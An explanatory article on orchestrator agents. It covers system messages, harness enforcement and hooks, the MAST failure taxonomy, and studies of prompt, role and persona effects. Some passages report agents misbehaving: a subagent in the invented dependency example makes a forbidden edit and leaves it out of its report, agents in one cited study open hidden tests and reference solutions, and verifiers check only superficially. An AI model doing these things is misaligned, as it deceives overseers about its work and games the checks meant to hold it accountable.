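# System messages for orchestrator agents: how written instructions affect delegation, verification and stopping

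## What is an orchestrator agent, and what does its system message tell it?

An orchestrator agent is a language model that splits a task into parts, assigns them to other agents, called subagents, checks their results and decides when to stop. Developers use orchestrators for work too large or varied for a single conversation with one model, such as searching hundreds of web pages or changing most of the files in a program. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes three situations in which several agents consistently did better than one: when leftover material from one subtask interferes with the next, when subtasks can run in parallel, and when subtasks need different tools or instructions. In other situations, in Anthropic's experience, the drawbacks of coordinating several agents typically outweigh the benefits.

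Much of an orchestrator's behaviour depends on its system message, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The system message can give the model a role, rules for planning and delegating, limits on what it may access or change, and a condition for stopping. The model may fail to follow these instructions. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, supplies the tools, runs the model repeatedly and can enforce limits in code. When an orchestrator behaves well, it is often hard to tell from the outside whether this is because of the system message or the harness.

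### Origins

The role-based frameworks of 2023 were modelled on companies. In MetaGPT and ChatDev, the designers gave agents job titles, such as programmer and tester, and set the order in which work passed between them. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites MetaGPT and AutoGen, another 2023 framework, as examples of hand-coded role assignment, in which a human decides in advance which agent does what. More general orchestrators followed in 2024. In Microsoft's Magentic-One, for instance, one agent writes a plan, picks which specialist acts next and revises the plan when progress stalls.

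In 2025 the design moved into products. Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released Codex CLI, both programming agents. In June Anthropic described the Research feature of its Claude assistant, in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents at once. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, this system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent in the company's internal tests. Anthropic's own analysis, which ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, translated into Chinese, found that the number of tokens used (the word fragments that models read and write) explained 80 percent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of web search, so prompting was probably not the main reason for the improvement. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, followed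 in early 2026. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that within weeks hundreds of thousands of people had connected it to their email, calendars and files.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. The harness makes it an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. In the basic loop, the turn ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, whether or not the work is complete.

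*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) prints the entire loop of Ark, a small coding agent for teaching and research, in 18 lines. Ark's model has to signal that it is done by choosing an explicit "finish" action. The harness then passes the proposed change to a separate function, and if that function returns nothing, the loop continues as though the model had never tried to finish. A limit on the number of rounds stops a run that would otherwise go on indefinitely.

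Models keep no memory between calls, so the harness must resend everything the model needs each time. All of this, plus the reply, must fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for one call. When a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Simpler programs drop the oldest part, and Zhu and colleagues warn that this can silently remove an early constraint that still applies.

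A subagent is another loop with its own context window. The orchestrator starts one with a tool call, and the text in that call is the delegation message. Anthropic describes this text as the only channel from the parent to the subagent in the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude. The subagent also has its own system message, its tool definitions and, where the settings load it, a file of project instructions called CLAUDE.md. It does not receive the orchestrator's system message, conversation or tool results. The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message, not its searches or failed attempts. In DecisionBench, the receiving model likewise gets the text of the subtask and its own system prompt, but none of the earlier turns.

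A rule in the orchestrator's system message therefore does not reach a subagent unless somebody passes it on. Either the orchestrator copies it into the delegation message or the developer puts it somewhere the subagent will load it. Even the project file is not a sure route. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for Claude Code as of July 2026, two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, skip that file to keep research fast and cheap. (Neither can edit files, which limits the damage.)

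### What can ask and what can enforce

The instructions and limits on an orchestrator sit in four places.

| Layer | Usual author | Typical content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Developer | Role and standing rules | Asks |
| User message | User | The task at hand | Asks |
| Tool description | Developer or tool supplier | What a tool does and when to use it | Asks |
| Harness code | Developer | The loop, permissions, limits | Enforces |

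The three kinds of text reach the model as one long prompt. In OpenAI's interface, every item has a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. OpenAI uses "system" and "developer" for what other companies call the system message. The role indicates how much weight the model should give an item, but it does not stop the model from acting against that item. Conflicts between system and user messages are known to make models drop constraints.

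Tool descriptions also affect delegation. Claude Code's model uses a short description of each subagent's purpose to decide when to call it. The model can fail to follow a description, but it cannot use a tool that the harness doesn't provide. For example, a subagent that has only tools for reading and searching cannot edit a file, whatever its instructions say.

Codex describes the agent's limits in a message but enforces them separately. At the start of a conversation, the harness inserts a message that lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when to ask for permission. Shell commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that would enforce its limits even without the message. The sandbox covers less than a reader of the message might assume, because third-party tools run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

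Developers can add their own enforcement through hooks, scripts that the harness runs at fixed points. Anthropic presents them as a way to make certain actions always happen, without relying on the model to choose them. In an example from Anthropic's hooks documentation, a script inspects a shell command before it runs, finds that it would delete a folder and its contents, and blocks it. The harness then shows the model the reason. Code can also enforce numerical limits. Claude Code can cap a subagent's turns, and DecisionBench allows ten delegations per task.

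However, code can enforce only the instructions it can check. A few lines of script can enforce "Do not write to this folder", but not "Delegate only when it is worth the cost", which requires judgement. Anthropic offers hooks in which a Claude model evaluates a condition, but these again rely on a model's judgement.

### The parts of an orchestrator's system message

Valente lists six jobs for a coding agent's system prompt: setting the role, fixing the response format, describing the tools, stating the constraints, guiding decisions and defining when the task is over. An orchestrator also needs rules for delegation. Two published prompts differ greatly in length. The base prompt in DecisionBench has five sentences and about 65 words, while the lead-agent prompt from Anthropic's public cookbook, which ArthurChiao reprints in English, has well over two thousand words.

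Both system messages open with a role. DecisionBench uses "You are an orchestrator agent solving the user's task", and the cookbook tells the model it is an expert research lead. The rest is mostly rules about what to do and, often, under what conditions. For planning, DecisionBench tells the model to plan before acting and keep track of open subgoals. The cookbook is much more prescriptive. It tells the model to first classify the query as one question that benefits from several perspectives, a set of independent questions, or a simple lookup, and it sets out a different kind of plan for each.

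The cookbook's delegation rules cover how many subagents to start and what to write to them. A simple query gets one subagent, a standard one two or three, and a very broad one five to ten, with a maximum of twenty. Each delegation message should include, as appropriate, a research objective, the expected output, background, key questions, suggested sources, the tools to use and the boundaries of the task. *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, reduces the list to objective, output, tools and boundaries. DecisionBench's base prompt only permits the model to call other models, though some experimental conditions add guidance on when to do so.

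Constraints limit how the model may do the work. The cookbook forbids the orchestrator to use tools that write to or change the user's connected services, and to hand the final report to a subagent. DecisionBench states only preferences for fewer calls and for parallel calls. Both include few instructions on verification. DecisionBench asks for the tool result behind each factual claim, and the cookbook tells the model to note discrepancies between sources and to consider whether the collected facts answer the question. Neither requires a separate checker. The example verifier in Anthropic's guide to multi-agent systems, by contrast, must run the complete test suite before it may report a pass.

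DecisionBench's base prompt has no stopping rule or output format. The cookbook tells the model to stop once further research brings diminishing returns and the answer is good enough, and then to submit a Markdown report without citations, because another agent adds those later.

The harness sends the system message with every call, so each extra line adds tokens, although Bolin notes that providers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of a prompt stays identical. Longer prompts are also more likely to contain conflicting rules. The cookbook tells the orchestrator to do trivial tasks itself, and in the next line to start at least one subagent even for simple tasks. Developers tend to lengthen these prompts by adding rules to fix problems they notice. Ark's prompt grew from 13 lines to 33, and one of the additions, a rule to read every file before changing it, came after Valente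 saw the model propose changes to files it had never opened. A published prompt is good evidence of what developers chose to write, but finding out whether a given line has any effect requires an ablation, an experiment that removes the line and holds the rest fixed.

### An example: forty dependency upgrades

Most programs rely on packages of outside code, called dependencies, which need upgrading from time to time. The following system message is an invented example for an orchestrator that has to upgrade 40 dependencies.

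```
 1  You are the orchestrator for a dependency upgrade in this repository.
 2  upgrades.txt lists 40 packages and their target versions.
 3  Before acting, group the packages that have to move together.
 4  Give each group to one subagent, one group at a time.
 5  Tell the subagent the packages, the versions and the report you expect.
 6  Do not change anything in the payments/ folder.
 7  After each report, read the diff and run the tests before accepting it.
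 8  If a package cannot move within these rules, restore it and mark it blocked.
 9  Finish only when every package is upgraded or blocked and all tests pass.
10  End with a table: package, old version, new version, status.
```

Line 1 is the role prompt, line 3 covers planning, lines 4 and 5 cover delegation, and line 6 is the constraint. Line 7 is the instruction to verify, lines 8 and 9 cover stopping, and line 10 sets the output format. Suppose the harness has no hooks, every agent can edit any file, and all tests pass before the work begins.

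The user asks for the upgrades. The harness sends the model the system message, the tool descriptions and the request. The model replies with a tool call to read upgrades.txt, and the harness appends the list. After searching the code, the model settles on 14 groups.

For the third group, a date library, the orchestrator writes a delegation message with instructions to upgrade the library from version 2 to version 3, run the tests and report what changed. The message follows line 5 exactly but leaves out line 6, which the subagent has no other way of knowing. The subagent installs version 3, and two tests fail because a file in the payments folder calls a function that the new version no longer has. The subagent edits that file, runs the tests again and reports that the upgrade is complete and all tests pass, which is true, but it doesn't mention payments.

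The outcome now depends on line 7. If the orchestrator only reran the tests, it would accept the work, because the tests check how the code behaves, not which folder the subagent edited. In this run it also reads the diff, the record of changed lines, and finds the edit. It undoes the change and delegates the group again, adding the payments rule to the message. The second subagent reports that version 3 cannot work without a change in that folder. The orchestrator restores version 2 and marks the package blocked, as line 8 requires.

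The upgrades in the remaining groups succeed. The orchestrator runs the full test suite, which passes, and writes its closing table, with 39 packages upgraded and one blocked. The harness ends the run because this message contains no tool call, so it would also have done so if the model had written a confident table after 25 packages.

Some of these lines could move into code. The newsletter article *Agent Hooks* discusses two very similar rules, a ban on editing certain files and a requirement to run tests before finishing, and recommends hooks for behaviour that should occur every time. In the example, a hook could reject any edit under payments/, provided that it also covers the subagents and the shell commands they could use to change a file without the editing tool. A completion gate, a check that can reopen the work when the agent tries to finish, could run the test suite, but it would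 also have to compare the installed versions with upgrades.txt. The suite passed before the first upgrade, so a gate that ran only the tests would accept a run in which the orchestrator had done nothing.

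## What goes wrong in orchestrated systems, and how much does a better prompt repair?

In the dependency example, one rule missing from a delegation message led to a forbidden edit. Orchestrated systems fail in many other ways, and in controlled tests better prompts have fixed a modest share of the failures. In the two best-known tests, systems with rewritten prompts solved about ten more of 200 mathematics problems and three more of 32 programming tasks. Redesigning the system instead gave a somewhat larger gain in programming, but not in mathematics.

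Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran both tests in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* after a larger project, a catalogue of failures called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Many later studies use its categories, so how the team derived them matters.

### The MAST taxonomy

The data are 1,642 traces, or full records of runs, from seven frameworks: ChatDev, MetaGPT, Magentic-One, HyperAgent, OpenManus, AG2 (the continuation of AutoGen) and a system for the AppWorld benchmark. In the AppWorld system, one agent coordinates others that each operate a single service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general assistance. More than half of the runs used GPT-4 family models, and about a quarter used two open models, one of them the small CodeLlama-7b. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent, but the systems faced different tasks, so these rates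 cannot be used to rank the frameworks.

Six experts read 150 traces from five of the frameworks, averaging over 15,000 lines each, without starting from a list of expected failures. They noted each faulty behaviour and compared it with the others until further traces revealed nothing new, which took each expert more than 20 hours. Three experts then tested the draft definitions in three rounds. In each round they labelled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but it comes from very few traces and from people who had spent about ten hours settling what the labels meant. On two frameworks not used to draft the definitions, kappa was 0.79.

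OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, with the definitions and some human-labelled examples in its prompt. Its kappa against the experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 without the examples. It found 77 percent of the failures that the experts had marked, and 83 percent of its own labels matched theirs. Another weakness is that such an annotator has access only to the trace. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can lower agreement with human experts, using 50 automated research runs. A model that read the transcript in a single call reached a kappa of 0.53 with the experts. An agent that could also open the data files and run the code reached 0.75, because some failures, such as a reported result that the code does not produce, cannot be detected from the text alone.

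MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
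| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
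| Task verification | Premature termination | 6.2% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures the annotator labelled. They do not mean that agents disobeyed the task in 11.8 percent of runs. The shares also depend on which runs were collected. In 270 of the 400 runs with open models, the annotator marked the agents as unaware of termination conditions, meaning that they did not recognise when to stop. The stopping problem also varied with the framework, since with the same Qwen model ChatDev tended to carry on too long and MetaGPT to stop too early. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for rule-based checks on agent workflows, points out that the published shares have changed between revisions of the paper, and some older figures still circulate. *Silent Failure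 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, gives 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent for the three categories, where the later version has 44.2, 32.3 and 23.5.

Six of the modes concern matters that a system message usually covers: the task, the role, when to stop and whether to check. Together they account for 49.2 percent of the labelled failures. This does not show that better wording could remove half of all failures, because the labels describe what an agent did and not why. When a user asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, it wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. A second request explicitly ruled out a fixed list, but ChatDev produced one again, along with new errors. Many of the verifier agents in the traces were told to check thoroughly but checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled. One chess program passed its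 reviews in ChatDev although it had bugs when run and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

### Two attempts at repair

Cemri and colleagues argue that failures like these often come from the system's design, and that stronger models or small fixes will not be enough. To test simple fixes, they tried both a better prompt and a new structure in two of the frameworks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

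| Version | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 | 84.25 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| Better prompts | 89.75 | 89.00 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
| New structure | 85.50 | 88.83 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

The AG2 test used 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems with deliberate complications. In the original version, a student agent worked with an assistant that could run Python code. The better prompt arranged the old instructions under headings and added two sections. The first contained instructions to verify the solution step by step, in a part of the answer marked VERIFICATION, before giving the result. The second contained instructions to answer "None" if the problem lacked necessary data. The new structure replaced the pair with three agents: a problem solver without tools, a coder, and a verifier that evaluated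 their solutions. Only the verifier could end the conversation. Each version ran six times with each model.

With GPT-4, the better prompt raised the score by five percentage points, or ten problems per run, while results for the same version typically varied by one or two points. The new structure raised it by 0.75 points. A Wilcoxon test, which compares two sets of results by rank, gave a p-value of 0.4 for this gain, meaning that chance alone would often produce one as large. With GPT-4o, each change raised the score by nearly five points, with a p-value of 0.03. If the test paired the six repetitions, 0.03 is the lowest possible p-value, and the changed version must have scored higher in all six. So there is good evidence that both changes helped GPT-4o, but no evidence that one helped more than the other.

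It is less clear which part of the prompt caused the improvement. In one AG2 run in the MAST collection, a problem about gift bows left out how much ribbon there was. The assistant correctly replied that it could not solve the problem, but the other agent kept repeating its request to continue and put the answer in a box. The original prompt gave the agents no way to end this exchange, whereas the rule about missing data gave the assistant an answer it could put in the box. This rule, rather than the verification section, may explain some of the ten extra problems solved. The three-agent version had a similar rule in its verifier's prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of checking either.

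ChatDev's original role prompts were vague, telling every agent that it worked at ChatDev and shared "a common interest in collaborating" with its colleagues. The researchers had seen a product officer agent end discussions before all the constraints had been covered. The revised prompts set out responsibilities and reporting lines, gave the chief executive agent the authority to end conversations, and told the tester to look for edge cases specific to the task. The researchers also redesigned the workflow. ChatDev normally passes work through its phases in a fixed order, but the new version repeated them until the chief technology officer (CTO) agent confirmed that the work satisfied all the reviews, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. This is a kind of completion gate in which a model, rather than a test suite, decides whether the work is finished.

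On the team's own set of 32 programming tasks, such as a chess game or a body-mass calculator, ChatDev solved 8 with the original version, 11 with the revised prompts and 13 with the loop. These numbers are too small to establish much. In the most favourable case, the loop kept all eight original successes and added five. If the loop made no difference and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five changes would go in the same direction about 6 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, the figure is 25 percent for the three extra tasks solved with the revised prompts, and 50 percent for the two-task difference between the prompts and the loop. The team reports no repeated runs for ChatDev. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the original version already solved almost 90 percent, and neither change added as much as two percentage points.

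The loop also gave the agents more attempts at each program, so its gain, if real, could have come from those attempts, from the CTO agent's judgement about when to stop, or from both. A version with the same number of rounds but no approval step would have separated the two effects.

The ChatDev figures often appear without this background. The paper's main text attributes the 9.4-point gain to a workflow change in one place and to better role specifications in another, while the appendix lists it under prompts. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) cites 15.6 points as roughly the most that prompt engineering and similar manual changes achieved, although in the original experiment the loop produced that result. It contrasts this with improvements of up to 53 percent from structural changes, but for that figure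 it refers to an earlier blog post and gives no experimental details.

### Does structure matter more than wording?

Cemri and colleagues conclude from the failures that the annotator found in the traces that structural changes were more effective than prompt changes in both AG2 and ChatDev. But in AG2, the better prompt solved clearly more problems than the new structure with GPT-4, and about as many with GPT-4o. In ChatDev, the new structure solved two more tasks than the better prompt. Counting failures and counting solved problems can give different results because successful runs also contain failures, so a system can have fewer harmless failures without solving more problems.

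The two kinds of change also overlap. The new structure in AG2 came with three new system messages, and the new prompts in ChatDev altered the workflow by changing which agent could end a conversation.

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) separated the effects of roles and connections more cleanly. It studied systems, running on the small open model GPT-oss-20B, in which an algorithm selects the agents' roles and the connections between them for one type of question. The researchers replaced either the roles or the connections with ones selected for a different type and left the other unchanged. Across six sets of questions, mismatched connections changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +2.8 percentage points, while mismatched roles lowered it by between 8.6 and 18.6 points. The role text therefore mattered much more than the connections in these systems. However,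 the experiment shows only that an unsuitable prompt can do a lot of damage. Improving a prompt that already suits the task could still have only a small effect.

Results in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also weaken the case for preferring structure in general. Changing the team mainly changed how the systems failed. Agents agreed too early and ignored corrections about as often regardless of team size, roles, hierarchy or model. Better evidence did reduce failures.

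A third possibility is that the main weakness lies in the models. Fei and colleagues argue this from 800 research runs with eight combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. In all eight, agents failed to check their output against their findings and revise it when the two did not match. But six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the study cannot fully separate the model's effect from that of the program around it. Fei and colleagues also leave open whether better orchestration could make up for the weakness. Together, these studies do not support a general ranking of prompts, structure and models.

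### Failures in newer models

The models in the MAST collection date from 2025 or earlier, so its failure rates are now of historical interest. No later study has repeated the measurement with the same frameworks and tasks, but several from 2026 have applied the taxonomy, or a similar one, to newer models in other settings.

Sebin and colleagues used it on 310 runs of ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent must find the cause of a fault in a computer system. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, contained 2.6 different failure modes on average, compared with 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Having fewer failure modes per run makes the stronger model's failures easier to diagnose.

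Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other mode. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, give the figures for the same three models:

| Model | Incorrect verification in failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap follows from the definition. If an agent checks a wrong answer and then submits it, the check must have missed the error, so the label will be more common in failed runs. The gap doesn't measure how many of these runs a better check would have saved. Repeated steps were common in both groups (59 percent of failed and 71 percent of successful runs with Gemini), probably because looking at the same measurement twice is a normal part of finding a fault. Jha and colleagues also print shares for all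 14 modes, supposedly from their own runs, but every share matches the 2025 figure almost exactly, so these are almost certainly the old numbers.

Verification was also the largest problem in *CLI-Universe* (2026), which attributes each failed run on a set of command-line tasks to its main cause. Verification failures, which here include stopping too early, made up 47 to 60 percent of failures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude's most common failure was a check too shallow to reveal the error (36 percent of its failures). GPT-5.3-Codex more often skipped the check or got it wrong (47 percent). An instruction to verify might therefore need to tell GPT-5.3-Codex to check at all and explain to Claude what a sufficient check would be.

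These figures and the 23.5 percent for verification in MAST come from methods too different to show that the problem has doubled. The later study counts one failure per failed run, whereas MAST counts every failure the annotator finds. The later study also tests agents on tasks that don't require a team, which leaves less room for failures between agents and so raises the share of every other kind of failure.

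Problems between agents reappear when a second agent is involved. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a model carries out a task and can consult a stronger one. The most common failures were incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input. The latter made up only 1.9 percent of failures in the 2025 collection. A manual review of 40 runs confirmed that the working model received the advice but did not act on it.

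Models have improved unevenly across skills. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents artificial escape-room puzzles in which every step has a known answer. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48 percent of the rooms, GPT-5.4 24.4 percent and the older GPT-4.1 17.1 percent. Yet GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-4.1 at choosing which puzzle to do next, with 65.6 percent correct against 70.9 percent. Verification steps succeeded 98.8 percent of the time on average, in sharp contrast to the other studies, probably because the benchmark's workflow prescribes the check and the agents did not have to decide when to check or what to look for.

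Some later work questions the taxonomy. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) studied problems that developers reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that 63 percent were of types missing from MAST. This reflects a difference in scope, since many of those problems arose while people were building and maintaining a system. Failures are also hard to label consistently. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures in multi-agent systems. They agreed least (kappa 0.374) on whether an agent was repeating itself or had stalled. That study uses its own categories, but repeated steps are the most common failure in MAST, at 15.7 percent, so that figure deserves some caution.

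*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models in this group of studies, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and could not see one another's files. This setup differs from the usual orchestrator with subagents, and the researchers make claims only about which failures occur, not how often. Still, some of the failures are familiar. For example, agents that passed on part of a task sometimes left out limits such as a maximum price, much as the orchestrator in the dependency example left out the payments rule.

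The wording of the task strongly affected whether agents contacted each other. They usually made contact when the text named the agent that held a missing document, but often did not when they had only a directory of available agents. In one legal task, the lead agent's report listed an expert's statement as "not provided", although another agent had it and the lead agent had never asked for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The only factual checks were those the system ran automatically, for example by comparing two sets of results and returning a failure when they differed.

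## Does naming the model a manager change how it behaves?

Naming a model the manager had no reliable effect on results in the experiments that come closest to testing this. Descriptions of character change behaviour in ways a developer could not easily predict, and the authority to send work back changes both a team's output and its cost. Role prompts often combine a title, a description of character and this authority, as ChatDev's revised prompts did.

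### Label, character and authority

Suppose the system message in the dependency example began: "You are the engineering manager. You are careful and decisive. Only you may mark a package as blocked."

The first sentence is a label. Language models learn from human writing, so the word "manager" could make the model more likely to do what managers do in that writing, such as assigning tasks and summarising progress. The label doesn't specify which tasks to assign, or when. The second sentence describes a character. It could change how much evidence the model looks for before it acts, but the model has to work out what being careful means in this repository. The third sentence gives the model, rather than another agent, authority over a particular decision.

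Only the third sentence is an operating rule, because it tells the agents what to do under a stated condition. If a package seems impossible to upgrade, the subagent reports this and the orchestrator decides. A reader of the trace can check whether that happened, and the harness could reject a "blocked" mark from any agent except the orchestrator. There is no similar way to check whether a model has obeyed the instruction to be a manager.

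*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) defines leadership as a small set of explicit control actions, so researchers can test one by removing it while the others stay active. Removing a phrase from a leadership prompt is a less clean test, because the phrase's effect depends on how the model interprets it.

### Tests of the label

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) comes closest to comparing an orchestrator with and without its role line. It reports 1,902 runs in which Claude Code agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on small Python tasks. In some teams, all agents were equal. In others, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, and the other agents' prompts didn't mention this.

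If the coordinator label had worked, messages should have concentrated on the agent that was given it. Destefanis and Aste looked for channels between agents that carried significantly more than an even share of the traffic. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on one task and two among 1,077 on the other.

The researchers had also predicted that a coordinator would help when two agents held contradictory versions of a rule and someone had to choose between them. With four agents, who could share files freely, coordinator teams succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and equal teams in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). With eight agents, equal teams did at least as well as coordinator teams. The gap was largest when agents were not allowed to share files, with equal teams succeeding in 20 of 20 runs and coordinator teams in 6 of 10. However, agents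 in these runs could open the hidden tests and the reference solution, and many did. The gap disappeared when the researchers replaced those files with decoys and repeated the runs. With only ten runs per configuration, each success rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The coordinator in this experiment was not a full orchestrator, because the experimenters had already divided the work and the agents ran in parallel as peers. The result shows that a title doesn't make a peer the centre of a team. The harness already puts an orchestrator at the centre, whatever its title. Removing the title might still change the orchestrator's decisions, but this study did not measure that.

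*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) tested role labels among peer agents in a discussion. In each group, one randomly chosen agent was labeled the "instructor" and the rest "students", though all had the same information about the task. The instructors did not simply dominate their groups.

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024) provides older evidence on the other side. Teams finished a task sooner, and their communication became more centralised, when a prompt appointed a leader. The comparison teams had no instructions about organisation, so the title may not have been what helped. The leaders also worked alongside the other agents instead of starting them as subagents.

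Most other research on labels concerns single models. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues added 162 roles to system prompts and asked models from four families 2,410 factual questions. The roles did not improve accuracy compared with a prompt that had no role, and the effect of each role was largely random. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert roles often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally lowered it. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered it.

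Labels can also affect agents that take actions. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave three models 23 identities, including religions, places of origin and jobs such as manager and CEO, and tested each model alone on five kinds of task. The largest drop was in a card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 percent without an identity to 45.0 percent as a person "from Africa". Scores for operating-system commands and database queries typically changed by only two to five points. In a simulated household, most of the origin identities raised DeepSeek-V3's score by four to six points, but those scores change in steps of two points, which suggests that the gain was two or three tasks out of about 50.

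Some of these changes may come from the extra text rather than the identity. The researchers assigned each identity in a short exchange before the task, not in a system message, and the baseline had no such exchange. A neutral exchange of the same length would have shown how much the extra text mattered. In the card game, all six origin identities lowered the scores of both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, which would be consistent with the exchange itself causing some of the drop. For orchestrators, the study is a reason to leave out irrelevant identities, but it provides little evidence about a relevant title such as "manager".

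In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model told to act as chief executive weighs conflicting advice from four executives, much as an orchestrator weighs reports from subagents, though here one model both simulates the advisers and makes the decision. Every version of the test includes the chief executive role, so the scores can't show whether being called chief executive helps.

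### Tests of character

In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) kept the tasks, workflow and role instructions fixed and changed only the personality and emotion in the agents' prompts. They tested 78 combinations on four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For programming, a planner wrote a plan, an implementer wrote the code and a reviewer accepted it or asked for changes, up to three times. For code review, a supervisor combined comments from two writers and could send them back.

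When all three programming agents shared a profile, the best of 54 profiles solved between 7.1 and 11.3 percentage points more problems than the worst, depending on the model. That range overstates what a developer could gain. Almost any change of wording alters some answers, so the best of 54 prompts would beat the worst even if character had no consistent effect. The ranking of profiles was also almost unrelated from one model to another, with an average correlation of 0.05. For the largest model, only one profile beat the baseline, by 124 problems to 122 out of 282. (The baseline was the profile that each model chose to describe itself, so the experiment had no condition without a character.)

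The effects on behaviour were clearer. The table gives averages across the four models for the programming tasks.

| Profile | Tasks with a revision | Tasks revised when already correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 76.7% | 13.0% | 15,400 |
| Happiness | 58.7% | 4.3% | 12,900 |
| High conscientiousness | 74.8% | 11.3% | 16,100 |
| Low conscientiousness | 58.3% | 5.9% | 12,300 |

Fearful and conscientious teams checked more but did not solve more problems, and high conscientiousness slightly lowered the odds of success. The teams had no orchestrator, but the reviewer and the supervisor decided whether to accept work or return it, as an orchestrator does. An orchestrator described as meticulous may therefore return work that is already correct. The models tested were much weaker than current ones, so it is unknown how strongly current models would show this tendency.

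Character descriptions also transfer poorly between tasks. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three games, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. All three had the same structure and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around. Over 1,890 sessions with single agents, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the assigned personality did. Agents talked most in the outbreak and ran the most tests in the theft. In two of the three models, each of these habits was associated with lower success.

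The agent's title changed with the story, from student to engineer to detective, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the effect attributed to the story may come from the title.

Wording that named an action carried over better. One personality preferred learning through "conversation" and "discussion". When the researchers rewrote it in abstract terms, such as "collaborative epistemic exchange", a score for how consistently it behaved across the games fell from 0.22 to 0.01, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. They also told agents directly to spend at least 60 percent of their actions on one kind. This increased the chosen action in eight of nine cases, though the size of the increase still depended on the story. None of these agents delegated anything, but the result suggests that "read the diff before accepting a report" will work more consistently than "be thorough".

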